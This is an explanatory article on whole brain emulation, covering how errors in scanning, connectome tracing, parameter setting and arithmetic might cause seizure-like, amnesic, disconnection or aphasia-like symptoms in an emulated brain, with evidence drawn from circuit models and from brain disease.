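# Neurological and psychiatric symptoms from errors in whole brain emulation

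## What a brain emulation is and where errors enter

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap whose definitions later authors still use, describes the basic idea as scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original when it runs. Nobody has done this for a mammal. Early attempts will very likely contain errors, which may show up much as faults in a brain do, as seizures, paralysis, hallucinations, gaps in memory or persistent low mood. Anyone who starts such a model needs some idea of which errors lead to which symptoms, and of whether the emulation might suffer from them.

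A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other cells. When their combined effect pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell either more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. To predict what the network will do, a model needs both the connectome and parameters, which are numbers such as the strength of a synapse or the voltage at which a cell fires. Researchers must measure or estimate every parameter.

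### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also mimics the internal causes of those results. In their formal definition, the brain is a system whose state x changes from moment to moment by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). The computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

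*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model trained on somebody's diary to illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain. The model can reproduce the diarist's style, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary never mentions. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

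Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the strict definition has a problem, because even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences in the starting state growing until the model no longer matches the brain. They therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. In a test run, the emulation has to stay within the original's range but need not do exactly what the original would have done. Malfunction means activity or behaviour outside that range, and it may or may not involve suffering.

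Sandberg and Bostrom also grade degrees of success. A "functional brain emulation" only has to produce basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state. An "individual brain emulation" has to resemble the original brain more than any other, and keep most of its memories and skills. A "mind emulation", which has subjective experience, is a higher grade that they decline to examine. They say it is not obvious how the upper grades relate to the lower ones. A model might therefore reach a waking state, and perhaps have experiences, while being too inaccurate to count as an emulation of any particular person.

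### From tissue to a running model

In the first stage of emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, researchers record what they can of the living brain's activity. After death they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain, so researchers cannot go back for information the scan missed. Sandberg and Bostrom expect any method to cause some distortion, noise and data loss. They also note that emulation requires much larger volumes of tissue than ordinary neuroscience does and tolerates far less damage.

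The next step is to map the wiring. Software traces each cell through the stack of images and marks the synapses, and human proofreaders correct the result. The software can split one neuron in two, merge two separate neurons, or miss a synapse. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, cite the reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain, where manual proofreading pointed to missed connections. If synapses store memories, they argue, such omissions could erase or distort them, and the emulated person would appear to have retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. This is an inference from the larva reconstruction and from theories of memory, and nobody has observed it.

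Then the modellers have to set the parameters of the wiring diagram. This is hard because electron microscopy captures very little about which transmitters a cell releases, which receptors it carries or which ion channels set its excitability. Recordings from the living brain help, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often fail to single out one set of parameters. Two sets may fit the same data equally well but produce different behaviour in situations the recordings didn't cover. Mistakes at this stage can also affect far more connections than a single missed synapse does, because a wrong formula for estimating synapse strength from synapse size puts an error into every connection to which the modellers apply it.

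The brain also depends on the chemicals around its neurons and on signals from the body. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole populations of neurons respond. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators, a number that was still rising, and thought an emulation would probably need to include all their interactions. An emulation also needs hormones and nutrients in some form, and signals that stand in for sight, touch and the position of the limbs. Modellers can leave any of these out or supply them at the wrong level.

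The remaining errors come from arithmetic. The equations describe continuous change, but a digital computer advances them in discrete time steps and stores each value with limited precision. Linssen and Koene note that halving the time step roughly doubles the amount of computation, and that modellers often choose its length by rule of thumb. Some models store values in 8 bits or fewer instead of the usual 64, which saves a great deal of hardware when there are very many synapses. Longer time steps and lower precision both reduce costs, so there is a standing financial reason to accept less accuracy.

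All these errors act together when the model runs. Too much firing, for example, could come from missed inhibitory synapses, overestimated excitatory ones or a time step that is too long, and it may not be possible to identify the cause from the symptom alone. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore want checks at every stage, to keep bad data from disrupting later steps.

Errors can also come from the modellers' choice of how much biological detail to include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules of the brain down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants favoured levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons to models that track the concentrations of metabolites. Choosing a level assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events below that level affect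 those above it only in ways that a simpler rule can capture. If that assumption fails, a team could carry out every step correctly and still build a model that lacks something the brain needs.

### Where the work stands in late 2026

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, chiefly the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the fruit fly, with about 140,000. Zanichelli and colleagues place work on mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. The largest human sample is similar in size, which is 0.00007% of a human brain, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its approximately 16,000 neurons. Recording of neural activity is even less advanced. No team has recorded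 more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The highest figures are about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. Existing models also mostly leave out neuromodulation.

Worm simulations that join neurons, body and surroundings in a closed loop now reproduce basic behaviours. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the entire adult fly brain. The March 2026 essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says the model represents every neuron and connection in highly simplified form, ignoring differences in cell shape and much of the chemistry. Even so, it could predict which neurons respond to a given stimulus, and it identified pathways behind feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function, but weaker evidence that the omitted details don't matter, since feeding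 and grooming may be the behaviours that depend least on them.

Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, followed with a much bolder claim on 8 March 2026. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), announced that the company had used this brain model to control a simulated fly body with "91% behavior accuracy". He did not explain there how the company had measured this figure. He acknowledged that the team could not trace the actual motor neurons because the scan had not included the body, and that the fly cannot form long-term memories because the model has no plasticity (the capacity of synapses to change with experience). He also wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences and that the company takes the possibility of experience seriously.

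Others in the field objected, mainly to the word "uploaded". According to the essay, an event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and Eon then translates the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers that came pre-trained with the body model carry out these commands. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them. A simple script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video. In its own technical post, Eon cautions against reading the result as proof that structure alone can recover the fly's full range of behaviour.

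The modelling paper *The digital sphinx* makes a similar point through caricature, by putting a simulated worm's brain in a simulated fly's body. According to a reviewer's summary for the journal eLife, the combined model was built on deliberately absurd biological assumptions, yet after reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) it still produced a satisfying imitation of natural behaviour. Carboncopies, the foundation to which Linssen and Koene belong, responded to the episode by asking for careful definitions and agreed criteria of success.

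The critics seem right about what the video can establish. If a ready-made controller produces the walking, the walking is not evidence that the emulated brain is healthy, because it will look normal in almost any state of the brain model. A fly brain with many wrongly connected neurons, or one in something like a seizure, might still trigger "walk forward" often enough to seem healthy.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of work by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets a minimum standard for calling something an emulation. It must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types, and run at the timescale of spikes. Eon's fly, as described, comes fairly close, though Andregg mentions only a division into excitatory and inhibitory cells. (Shiu, a co-author of the report, holds equity in Eon, as the summary page discloses.) The standard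 doesn't measure fidelity, which is how closely an emulation matches its original. The fly's fidelity remains largely untested, and no emulation of a mammal's brain exists yet to test.

### Inherited disorders and built-in ones

In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) argue that even a perfect emulation of a healthy person would be prone to mental disorder. They reason that all mental functions are functions of the brain, and that the human brain has a propensity for mental disorder. A whole brain emulation at the level of the individual brain and above replicates all the brain's functions by definition, so it would have the same propensity. They focus on healthy people because a copy of an already disordered brain would obviously be disordered too.

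The argument is valid, and its conclusion may seem obvious, as the paper acknowledges, but it means in practice that a symptom does not prove an error. The paper cites a figure of 21% of American adults experiencing mental illness in 2020, so an emulation that becomes depressed may be working correctly. Linssen and Koene make a related point about testing, which is that if the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. An emulation should therefore be compared with the original rather than with an ideal of health. Even so, the same propensity to illness can lead to illness in some circumstances and not in others. Linssen and Koene expect a person's needs, goals and personality to shift simply from leaving a biological body, and an accurate copy could fall ill from its circumstances when the original never did.

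Krzanowski and Krzanowski also note that an emulation, like any artefact, would have construction flaws, and that some of these might look like mental disorders. They give this one paragraph and do not pursue it. Their main argument assumes an exact copy, so it does not apply to such flaws.

Linssen and Koene go a little further. They imagine companies selling emulations at different prices and suggest that particular design decisions in the cheaper ones could predispose people to mental disorders, or even "create new classes of mental disorder not found in nature". They offer no mechanism or example, and the work they cite for the idea, by Krzanowski and Krzanowski, does not address construction flaws. The idea is a conjecture, but a plausible one, because design decisions can produce states that no illness does, such as an emulation in which the strength of every synapse is rounded to the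 nearest of 256 values.

### Why brain disease serves as a guide, and where it misleads

There is no emulated mammal to examine, so the best available evidence comes from people with brain disorders. Patients can often describe what a disturbance feels like, and neurologists can often identify what has changed in the tissue. Recordings of activity and computer models seldom provide both kinds of information. If an emulation reproduces the causes of a brain's activity, the evidence from patients should apply to it too, because the same disturbance of the same mechanism should have similar effects. The comparison with disease cannot show whether those effects include experience.

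The comparison has a serious weakness, however. A stroke destroys one region and spares the others, and a dementia usually spreads over years. In both cases, the brain used to work and keeps adapting to the damage by strengthening some connections and rerouting functions, so the neurologist sees the combined effects of damage and adaptation. An emulation may be wrong everywhere from its first moment, with no earlier period of working properly in its new form. If, like Eon's fly, it has no plasticity, it cannot adapt. If its plasticity rules are wrong, adapting could make matters worse. A patient with a local injury can also use the remaining healthy tissue to notice that something is wrong and tell a doctor, but an emulation with a global error may have no intact part to do this with.

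Drugs are a closer parallel, since they act across much of the brain within an hour or so. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader noted that a tiny amount of LSD changes activity across the entire brain, and argued that a model missing a signalling pathway could work well until something engages that pathway, then break down. Another reader replied that LSD's effects already show in small groups of neurons in a dish, so modest tests would catch such an error before anyone built a whole brain. Both could be right about different errors. The parallel is still imperfect, because a drug wears off and it too acts on a brain that was already working.

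Genetic disorders are closer to emulation errors in another respect, because the fault can be present in every cell from conception. But a brain with a genetic disorder develops with the fault and has years to compensate. An emulation of an adult would start with the adult's memories and habits of perception, which are tuned to the original synapses, and would have to use them immediately with different synapses.

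## How much error a brain can absorb

Teams won't be able to remove every error from an emulation, so they have to decide how much to allow. An error budget sets how much error the model can have while staying within the original's range, and divides it among the scan, the parameters and the arithmetic. People disagree about how large the budget can be. Some expect each neuron to pass its small error on to thousands of others, so that the errors compound and the mind breaks down within minutes or even seconds. Others expect feedback, which already keeps thought fairly steady through tiredness and alcohol, to suppress an emulation's errors too. Some combine the two views and expect a sharp threshold of accuracy, with obvious breakdown below it and a perfect copy above it. If they are right, mild disorders in emulations should be rare.

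A simple rule illustrates the dispute. Let e(t) be the error in some quantity, such as a region's average firing rate, at step t, and suppose each step adds a new error d. Then e(t+1) = a × e(t) + d, where a is the share of the old error that survives each step. If a is 0.9, feedback removes a tenth of the old error at each step, and the error levels off at d/(1 − a), or 10d. If a is 1.1, the error passes 1,000d within 50 steps. A real brain is far more complicated, but feedback leaves some error even in this simple case, so an emulation could be stable and permanently a little wrong. Different quantities in the same brain can also have different values of a, in which case each expectation would be right about some of them.

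### Many settings, one rhythm

The best-known evidence for tolerance comes from the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives part of a crustacean's stomach by firing bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled it with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from absent to very strong, and each neuron one of five or six versions. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

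About 20% of the model circuits fired in the right order. Only 2.2%, or 452,516 circuits, also stayed within the lobsters' range on all 15 measured features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. Yet these circuits differed widely, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength tested, from zero to the maximum.

This suggests that an emulation need not get every parameter right, but almost 98% of the combinations failed. The successful ones work because their values suit each other, so there is no particular reason to expect independent errors in a working circuit to produce another working combination. Some parameters also have very little room for error. The seventh synapse was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance, or how easily current flows) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the team tested values up to 100.

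The results also count against a sharp threshold between working normally and breaking down. Nearly 3.6 million circuits fired in the right order but fell outside the lobsters' range on at least one feature, about eight times the number that passed every test. Others settled into a regular but faulty rhythm, in which one neuron skipped every second cycle or two neurons fired in reverse order. If partial faults are also this common in larger circuits, many faulty emulations would have something like a neurological disorder without breaking down completely.

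*Models Wagging the Dog*, by Nowotny and colleagues, questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. That objection matters less here, since an emulation is itself a model. Prinz and colleagues point out a more relevant limitation. A real circuit also has to work under many different neuromodulators, which might rule out some of the successful combinations.

### How neurons correct themselves

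Animals probably reach a working combination through homeostatic plasticity, the process by which neurons adjust their activity towards a target level. A neuron that fires too much, for example, takes in extra calcium, which can change how many channels and receptors it makes until its firing falls. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes theoretical and experimental evidence that neurons adjust both their ion channels and their synapses in this way. Prinz and colleagues suggest that the target may be the output of the whole circuit, perhaps with feedback from the muscles it drives. If that feedback is involved, an emulation without a realistic body would lack part of the mechanism.

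Modellers could build homeostatic plasticity into an emulation, which would probably let it tolerate more error. But homeostatic adjustments often take hours or days in living tissue, so they would have little effect in a test run of ten simulated seconds. A longer run might let the emulation recover, but it would remain in the faulty state until then, and if it can experience anything, it would experience that state.

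Homeostatic plasticity can also restore a neuron's usual firing rate while leaving it responding to the wrong inputs. This could happen if the strengths of its synapses were randomly wrong and the neuron scaled them all up or down together. Normal firing rates are therefore weak evidence that the original's memories have survived. If the modellers set the wrong target rate, homeostatic plasticity would push even a correctly copied neuron away from the original's behaviour.

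### Why good measurements can give a bad model

Modellers will not be able to measure every channel in a preserved brain, and the obvious way to fill the gaps is to use averages from other cells. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) showed that this can fail even with perfect data. The team built 2,000 model neurons with random strengths for five electrical currents and picked out the 164 that fired one spike per burst. These stood in for recordings of the same neuron in different animals. In 22 preparations of one real crab neuron, three potassium currents varied roughly three- to fourfold. A model built from the average values of the 164 fired three spikes per burst. Of 500 more models with values within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired a single spike per burst.

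A second spike needs enough sodium current to produce it and enough potassium current to reset the neuron after the first, so a one-spike neuron is short of at least one of them. Some of the 164 had little sodium current and others had little potassium current, but their average had a moderate amount of both, which was enough for extra spikes. Averaging often works, as Golowasch and colleagues acknowledge, and it worked for their neurons that fired several spikes per burst. They recommend measuring several properties together in the same cell. The danger would be greater in an emulation than in a single model neuron, because modellers would probably apply the same average to every cell of a given type.

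Even a model that behaves correctly may be close to failure. Marder's group investigated this in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), using 100 models of the pyloric circuit that produced a normal rhythm from different underlying values. The researchers changed the conductances in each model by random amounts, starting small and going up to 100%, and recorded how often the rhythm survived. Models that initially looked alike failed at different rates. In every model, changes to the neurons' own currents did more harm than changes to the synapses. In its assessment, the journal called the evidence compelling but asked for tests in other kinds of network.

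Crustaceans encounter heat stress in nature, and it can disrupt a working rhythm because it speeds up some channels more than others. A model tuned at a single temperature may lose its rhythm at others, but Marder's group had earlier developed models that keep their rhythm over a range of temperatures. An emulation would not have a fever unless someone simulated one, but fear, sleep or a simulated drug could have a comparable effect, so an emulation that looks healthy at rest might fail the first time it is frightened.

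If the 2025 result also holds in the human cortex, that is a problem for emulation, because electron microscopy barely captures the parameters that matter most.

The same study offers a template for setting an error budget. A team would first define acceptable behaviour from recordings of the original in several conditions, and build many models that meet the definition. It would then disturb one group of parameters at a time, by increasing amounts, and set that group's allowance at the largest disturbance at which, say, 95% of the models still pass. Finally, it would disturb all the groups together because, as Linssen and Koene warn, individually small effects can interact strongly.

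The choice of conditions matters because bad models will pass easy ones. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that harder tasks made artificial networks more alike in their activity and in their responses to unfamiliar situations, even though their connection strengths became less alike. Using this method on a whole mind would also raise an ethical problem, because it would mean deliberately creating many damaged minds. The first error budgets will have to come from isolated circuits and very simple animals, and nobody knows how well they will transfer.

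### One extra spike

The exact sequence of spikes in a circuit is much more fragile than its general pattern of activity. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in rat barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 more at the next stage and almost 22,000 at the one after. Inhibition and overlap between the neurons' targets stop this growth, but by then many neurons are firing at different times than they otherwise would have.

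In the rule above, a is well over 1 for exact spike times, but feedback can keep it below 1 for average firing rates. London and colleagues calculate that this amplification causes fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in a neuron's voltage that carry no information. They conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, because precise spike times would be too unreliable.

A single misplaced spike, perhaps from a rounding error, would therefore put an emulation on a different path almost immediately, but a stray spike would do the same to the original brain. Spike times can vary even without random noise inside the network. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose output neurons follow fixed rules, yet their spike times differ from trial to trial. So no emulation could match the original spike for spike, and a mismatch is not a sign of malfunction.

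Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, argues that a replica of a particular person would diverge from the original over time. That seems right, but the original would also behave differently if they could live the same day twice. Before the scan, a team would have to record the original many times in similar situations to measure how much their responses vary, and the emulation would have to stay within that range.

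The range of tolerable error will be narrower in some places than in others. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, studied mice touching objects with their whiskers. Over 70% of the spikes they recorded came in milliseconds-long periods after a touch. The responses varied less than random firing would, and often as little as is theoretically possible. Timing errors that are harmless elsewhere in the cortex might distort an emulation's sense of touch.

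The activity of a single cortical neuron can sometimes be detected. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations between the in- and out-degree of connectivity* cites experiments in which rodents could detect electrical stimulation of one neuron if it fired a rapid series of spikes. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, researchers used light to trigger spikes in single neurons of awake mice and could tell from the surrounding network's response where the spikes had come from. An emulation might therefore notice if one of its neurons fired constantly, though this is an inference from brief stimulation in rodents.

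### What the wiring leaves open

An accurate connectome narrows down what a brain might do, but it doesn't determine how excitable each neuron is. To study how much this matters, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used one artificial network, the "teacher", as a stand-in for a brain. A second network, the "student", had the same wiring but not the teacher's settings for individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

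The student model predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance, even when it had been matched to only a small number of neurons in the teacher, the simulated network it was meant to copy. Two of the teachers used wiring from real fly circuits, one for movement in larvae and one for sense of direction in adults. The predictions failed when the student lacked the teacher's wiring. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained (its dimensionality), not on the number of neurons. For example, the activity of a thousand neurons that always rises and falls together has only one dimension. Researchers can also use the theory to identify the neurons most worth recording.

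This suggests that a team would not have to record every neuron in a brain. But the two fly circuits do fairly specialised jobs, and the activity of a human brain over a lifetime presumably has far more dimensions. The teacher was also an artificial network of the same general type as the student, whereas a brain may contain mechanisms that the modellers have left out.

Some functions depend on the missing settings much more than others. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built models with the full wiring but random values for the neurons and synapses. These models predicted well whether cells respond more to light or dark, but predicted poorly which direction of motion they respond to most. Training the models on a visual task corrected this. An emulation with the right wiring but the wrong settings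 could see shapes and brightness but have trouble seeing movement.

Qian and colleagues found that when researchers observe only some of a circuit's neurons, a model can match the recorded activity of individual neurons and still work by a different mechanism from the circuit (*Partial Observation Can Induce Mechanistic Mismatches in Data-Constrained RNNs*, 2024).

### Which errors to worry about

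Whether an error is random or systematic often matters more than its size. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong inputs and the model misjudges each of them by about 20%, at random. The overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel, so the total is wrong by about 0.2% (20% divided by the square root of 10,000). But if a bad formula makes every input 20% too strong, the total is 20% too high. Even a small systematic error can be dangerous, because excitation and inhibition nearly cancel in much of the brain. With 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition, overestimating excitation alone by 5% doubles the difference between them, from 5 to 10 units, and may contribute to runaway excitation.

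Random errors can still do harm when overall measures look normal. According to *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a preprint on the fly larva, the overall response depends on the number and strength of connections, while the exact wiring determines where inputs are routed. Randomly misplaced connections might therefore leave overall activity intact but send signals to the wrong places.

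The effect of errors also depends on whether they are spread out or concentrated. A brain model that lacks 1% of its synapses everywhere may work tolerably well, whereas one that lacks the same number from a single pathway may lose a whole function. In the lobster model, a large change to most of the synapses could be harmless, but the same change to the seventh would nearly always ruin the rhythm. A wiring map can have the same average error rate in either case. Linssen and Koene similarly argue that reconstruction errors may be rare for the volume of tissue but still have a significant combined effect, depending on where they fall.

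The brain corrects some errors and accumulates others. Inhibition can curb a burst of excess firing in a fraction of a second, and homeostatic plasticity can correct a neuron's average firing rate over days. Nothing comparable restores a memory that the scan has lost, because the brain holds no separate record of what the memory should be. If the rules for learning are slightly wrong, each new experience may change the synapses in the wrong way, so the emulation could start well and get worse. Stable activity in a ten-second test is therefore weak evidence of the emulation's state a week later, because the test is too short to show either this decline or a slow recovery.

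## Wiring errors and the effects of local brain damage

An emulation will retain most of the mistakes that software makes when it turns images into a connectome. These include split errors (one neuron cut in two), merge errors (two neurons joined into one) and missed synapses. If the laboratory loses a section of tissue, every fibre that crossed it has a gap. Strokes and head injuries give some idea of what such mistakes would do, because they also destroy particular connections or regions.

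### From images to a wiring diagram

An electron microscope produces millions of overlapping images. Software aligns them into a three-dimensional volume, finds the membranes around cells and gives every point inside one membrane the same label. The labeled regions are fragments of neurons, and a second program joins fragments that appear to belong to the same neuron. Another program detects synapses and assigns each one a sending and a receiving cell. Proofreaders then correct the places where the software wrongly split or merged neurons.

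Thin fibres cause many of the wiring errors. According to Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the finest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres across, and each image point has to cover 10 to 20 nanometres. Some fibres are therefore only two or three points wide, and a little blur can hide them or make them seem to touch a neighbour. The team also has to choose how readily the program joins fragments, and a setting that leaves fewer fibres split will wrongly merge more of them.

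Damaged tissue also causes errors. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* reports that in data from FlyWire, the project that mapped an adult female fly's brain, missing slices left branches unfinished and shifted slices produced false connections. Some neurons had unusually dark interiors, possibly from injury during dissection, and the software traced these poorly too.

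Human tracers make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be biased in one direction. In *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, three teams independently traced the same part of one fly neuron, including its fine twigs. Their results were almost identical. One team missed one connection, which had few synapses, and the method was biased towards omitting connections rather than inventing them. This bias is sensible for research, but in an emulation it could systematically leave out weak connections more often than strong ones.

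### Error rates and the cost of checking

The errors differ between the parts of a neuron. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that the automatically traced dendrites, the branches that receive input, were mostly complete but often contained false merges. The axons, or output fibres, contained false merges and were also incomplete. For *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert checked 500 neurons of one type and found false merges in six (1.2%). All the classes of axon that project to other regions were fragmented. A false merge rate of 1.2% would affect about a billion of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

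Proofreaders have not corrected any mammalian sample evenly. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that MICrONS, the project that reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, had recorded 1,046,656 corrections by September 2024. Much of this work went into cells that particular studies needed, so some neurons are far more complete than others. In H01, the human sample, proofreaders had finished fewer than 1% of the neurons. An emulation built from such an unevenly corrected map would have good wiring in some places and poor wiring in others, and the poorly wired places might act like local brain damage.

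Proofreading a whole brain would be slow and expensive. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes per fruit fly neuron, or 23 to 35 years of full-time work for a whole fly brain. A complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, compared with $200–300 million for the imaging.

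Better software has since greatly reduced these figures. PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research, finds possible joins between fragments and checks whether the resulting shape is plausible for a neuron. Its developers report about a tenth as many errors in mouse axons as with earlier software. According to Asimov Press, a person can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of PATHFINDER's output an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 person-years. Google Research has since cut errors by 4.4% by training the system on artificial neurons, which it equates to saving 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. That implies a similar total of about 3,600 person-years. The two estimates may rest on the same assumptions, since both concern Google's system. A human brain is nearly 3,000 times larger and would take about ten million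 person-years.

Asimov Press nevertheless describes a path to mapping the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That would pay for 3,700 person-years at about $13 an hour, with nothing left for imaging, so the forecast must depend on other techniques reducing the human work much further. One candidate is protein barcoding, which gives each neuron a distinctive combination of labels. Software could then match the two ends of a broken axon even if it cannot trace the stretch between them.

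Teams will also face pressure to stop proofreading early. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software that could deliver 90% of the value of a guided proofreading workflow at 80% less cost. In a separate test on the male fly's nervous system, it attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, work that would have taken a proofreader four years. This raised the share of connections assigned to neurons by only 1.3 percentage points. A team with a limited budget could reasonably leave such fragments out, even though the original brain may have been using them.

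Software that relies on typical neuron shapes might also introduce errors. In H01, some fibres wrap themselves into giant knots that nobody had seen before, according to Viren Jain of Google Research, quoted by BetaNews. A program trained on ordinary neurons could mistake a real oddity for an error and remove it. This would be a particular problem when emulating someone whose brain is unusual.

### Why long axons fail first

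Suppose split errors fall independently along an axon, with an average spacing S. The chance that an axon of length L has no split is then exp(−L/S). Some human axons run 100 mm or more, for example between the two hemispheres, while many others end within a few millimetres. The same error rate affects them very differently:

| Average spacing of errors | 1 mm axon intact | 10 mm axon intact | 100 mm axon intact |
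|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 m | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 m | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

To keep 99% of the 100 mm axons, a team would need fewer than one split in about 10 metres of fibre. If the sections are 30 nanometres thick, an axon running straight across them passes through about 3.3 million sections, and the chance of losing it at each one must be no more than about three in a billion. Because a fly's brain is less than a millimetre wide, a method could produce an excellent fly connectome and still cut nearly every long connection in a human one.

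When an error splits an axon, the part attached to the cell body still makes its local connections, but the far part has no cell body to drive it, so its synapses stay inactive. *Automatic and accurate reconstruction of long-range axonal projections* notes that one error can remove an entire branch from a neuron or attach that branch to the wrong neuron. With enough such errors, each patch of cortex might look healthy in a recording yet receive little input from the rest of the brain.

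The formula may overstate the problem. Real errors cluster at damaged sections and thin stretches, and for the same average spacing, clustering leaves more axons untouched. Long axons also tend to be thicker than local ones, which makes them easier to follow, and proofreaders could check them first. A pathway can also work without all of its axons. In multiple sclerosis, which damages nerve fibres and their insulation, many lesions cause no symptoms that the patient notices. Perhaps 90% of the axons would be enough for movement or speech, but a memory that depends on a few particular axons could need more.

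Even so, uncorrected splits should damage long connections before short ones. The result would resemble a disconnection syndrome, in which two brain areas still work but cannot exchange signals. For instance, some people with damage to the left visual cortex and the fibres that cross from the right hemisphere can write a sentence but not read it back. Their right hemisphere still processes the words visually, but the information no longer reaches the language areas on the left.

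Disconnection can be hard to notice. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million axons between the hemispheres, and many of these patients seem normal in conversation. But they usually cannot name a key held unseen in the left hand, because touch from that hand goes mainly to the right hemisphere, while speech usually depends on the left. An emulation with the same fault might also seem normal in an interview. If wiring errors also cut the long axons that carry commands to the body, the emulation might not respond at all, even with its cortex active.

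### Language, recognition and attention

The symptoms of local damage depend mostly on where it is. Aphasia, a disturbance of language after brain damage, takes several forms, though many patients fit none of them neatly:

| Type | Speech | Understanding | Repeating a sentence | Usual site of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's | Slow, effortful | Fairly good | Poor | Left frontal lobe |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, with wrong or invented words | Poor | Poor | Left upper temporal lobe |
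| Conduction | Fluent, with errors in sounds | Good | Poor | Where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet |
| Global | Very little | Poor | Poor | Much of the left hemisphere |
| Anomic | Fluent, with trouble finding words | Good | Good | Various |

Neurologists long attributed conduction aphasia to a cut in the arcuate fasciculus, a tract that connects the temporal and frontal lobes. Many now give more weight to damage in the nearby cortex. In an emulation, the same symptom might therefore come from a missing tract or from a badly traced patch of cortex.

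Doctors sometimes mistake Wernicke's aphasia for confusion or psychosis, and people testing an emulation could make the same mistake. They could also wrongly conclude that a silent emulation experiences nothing, when a person with global aphasia may feel pain but be unable to say so.

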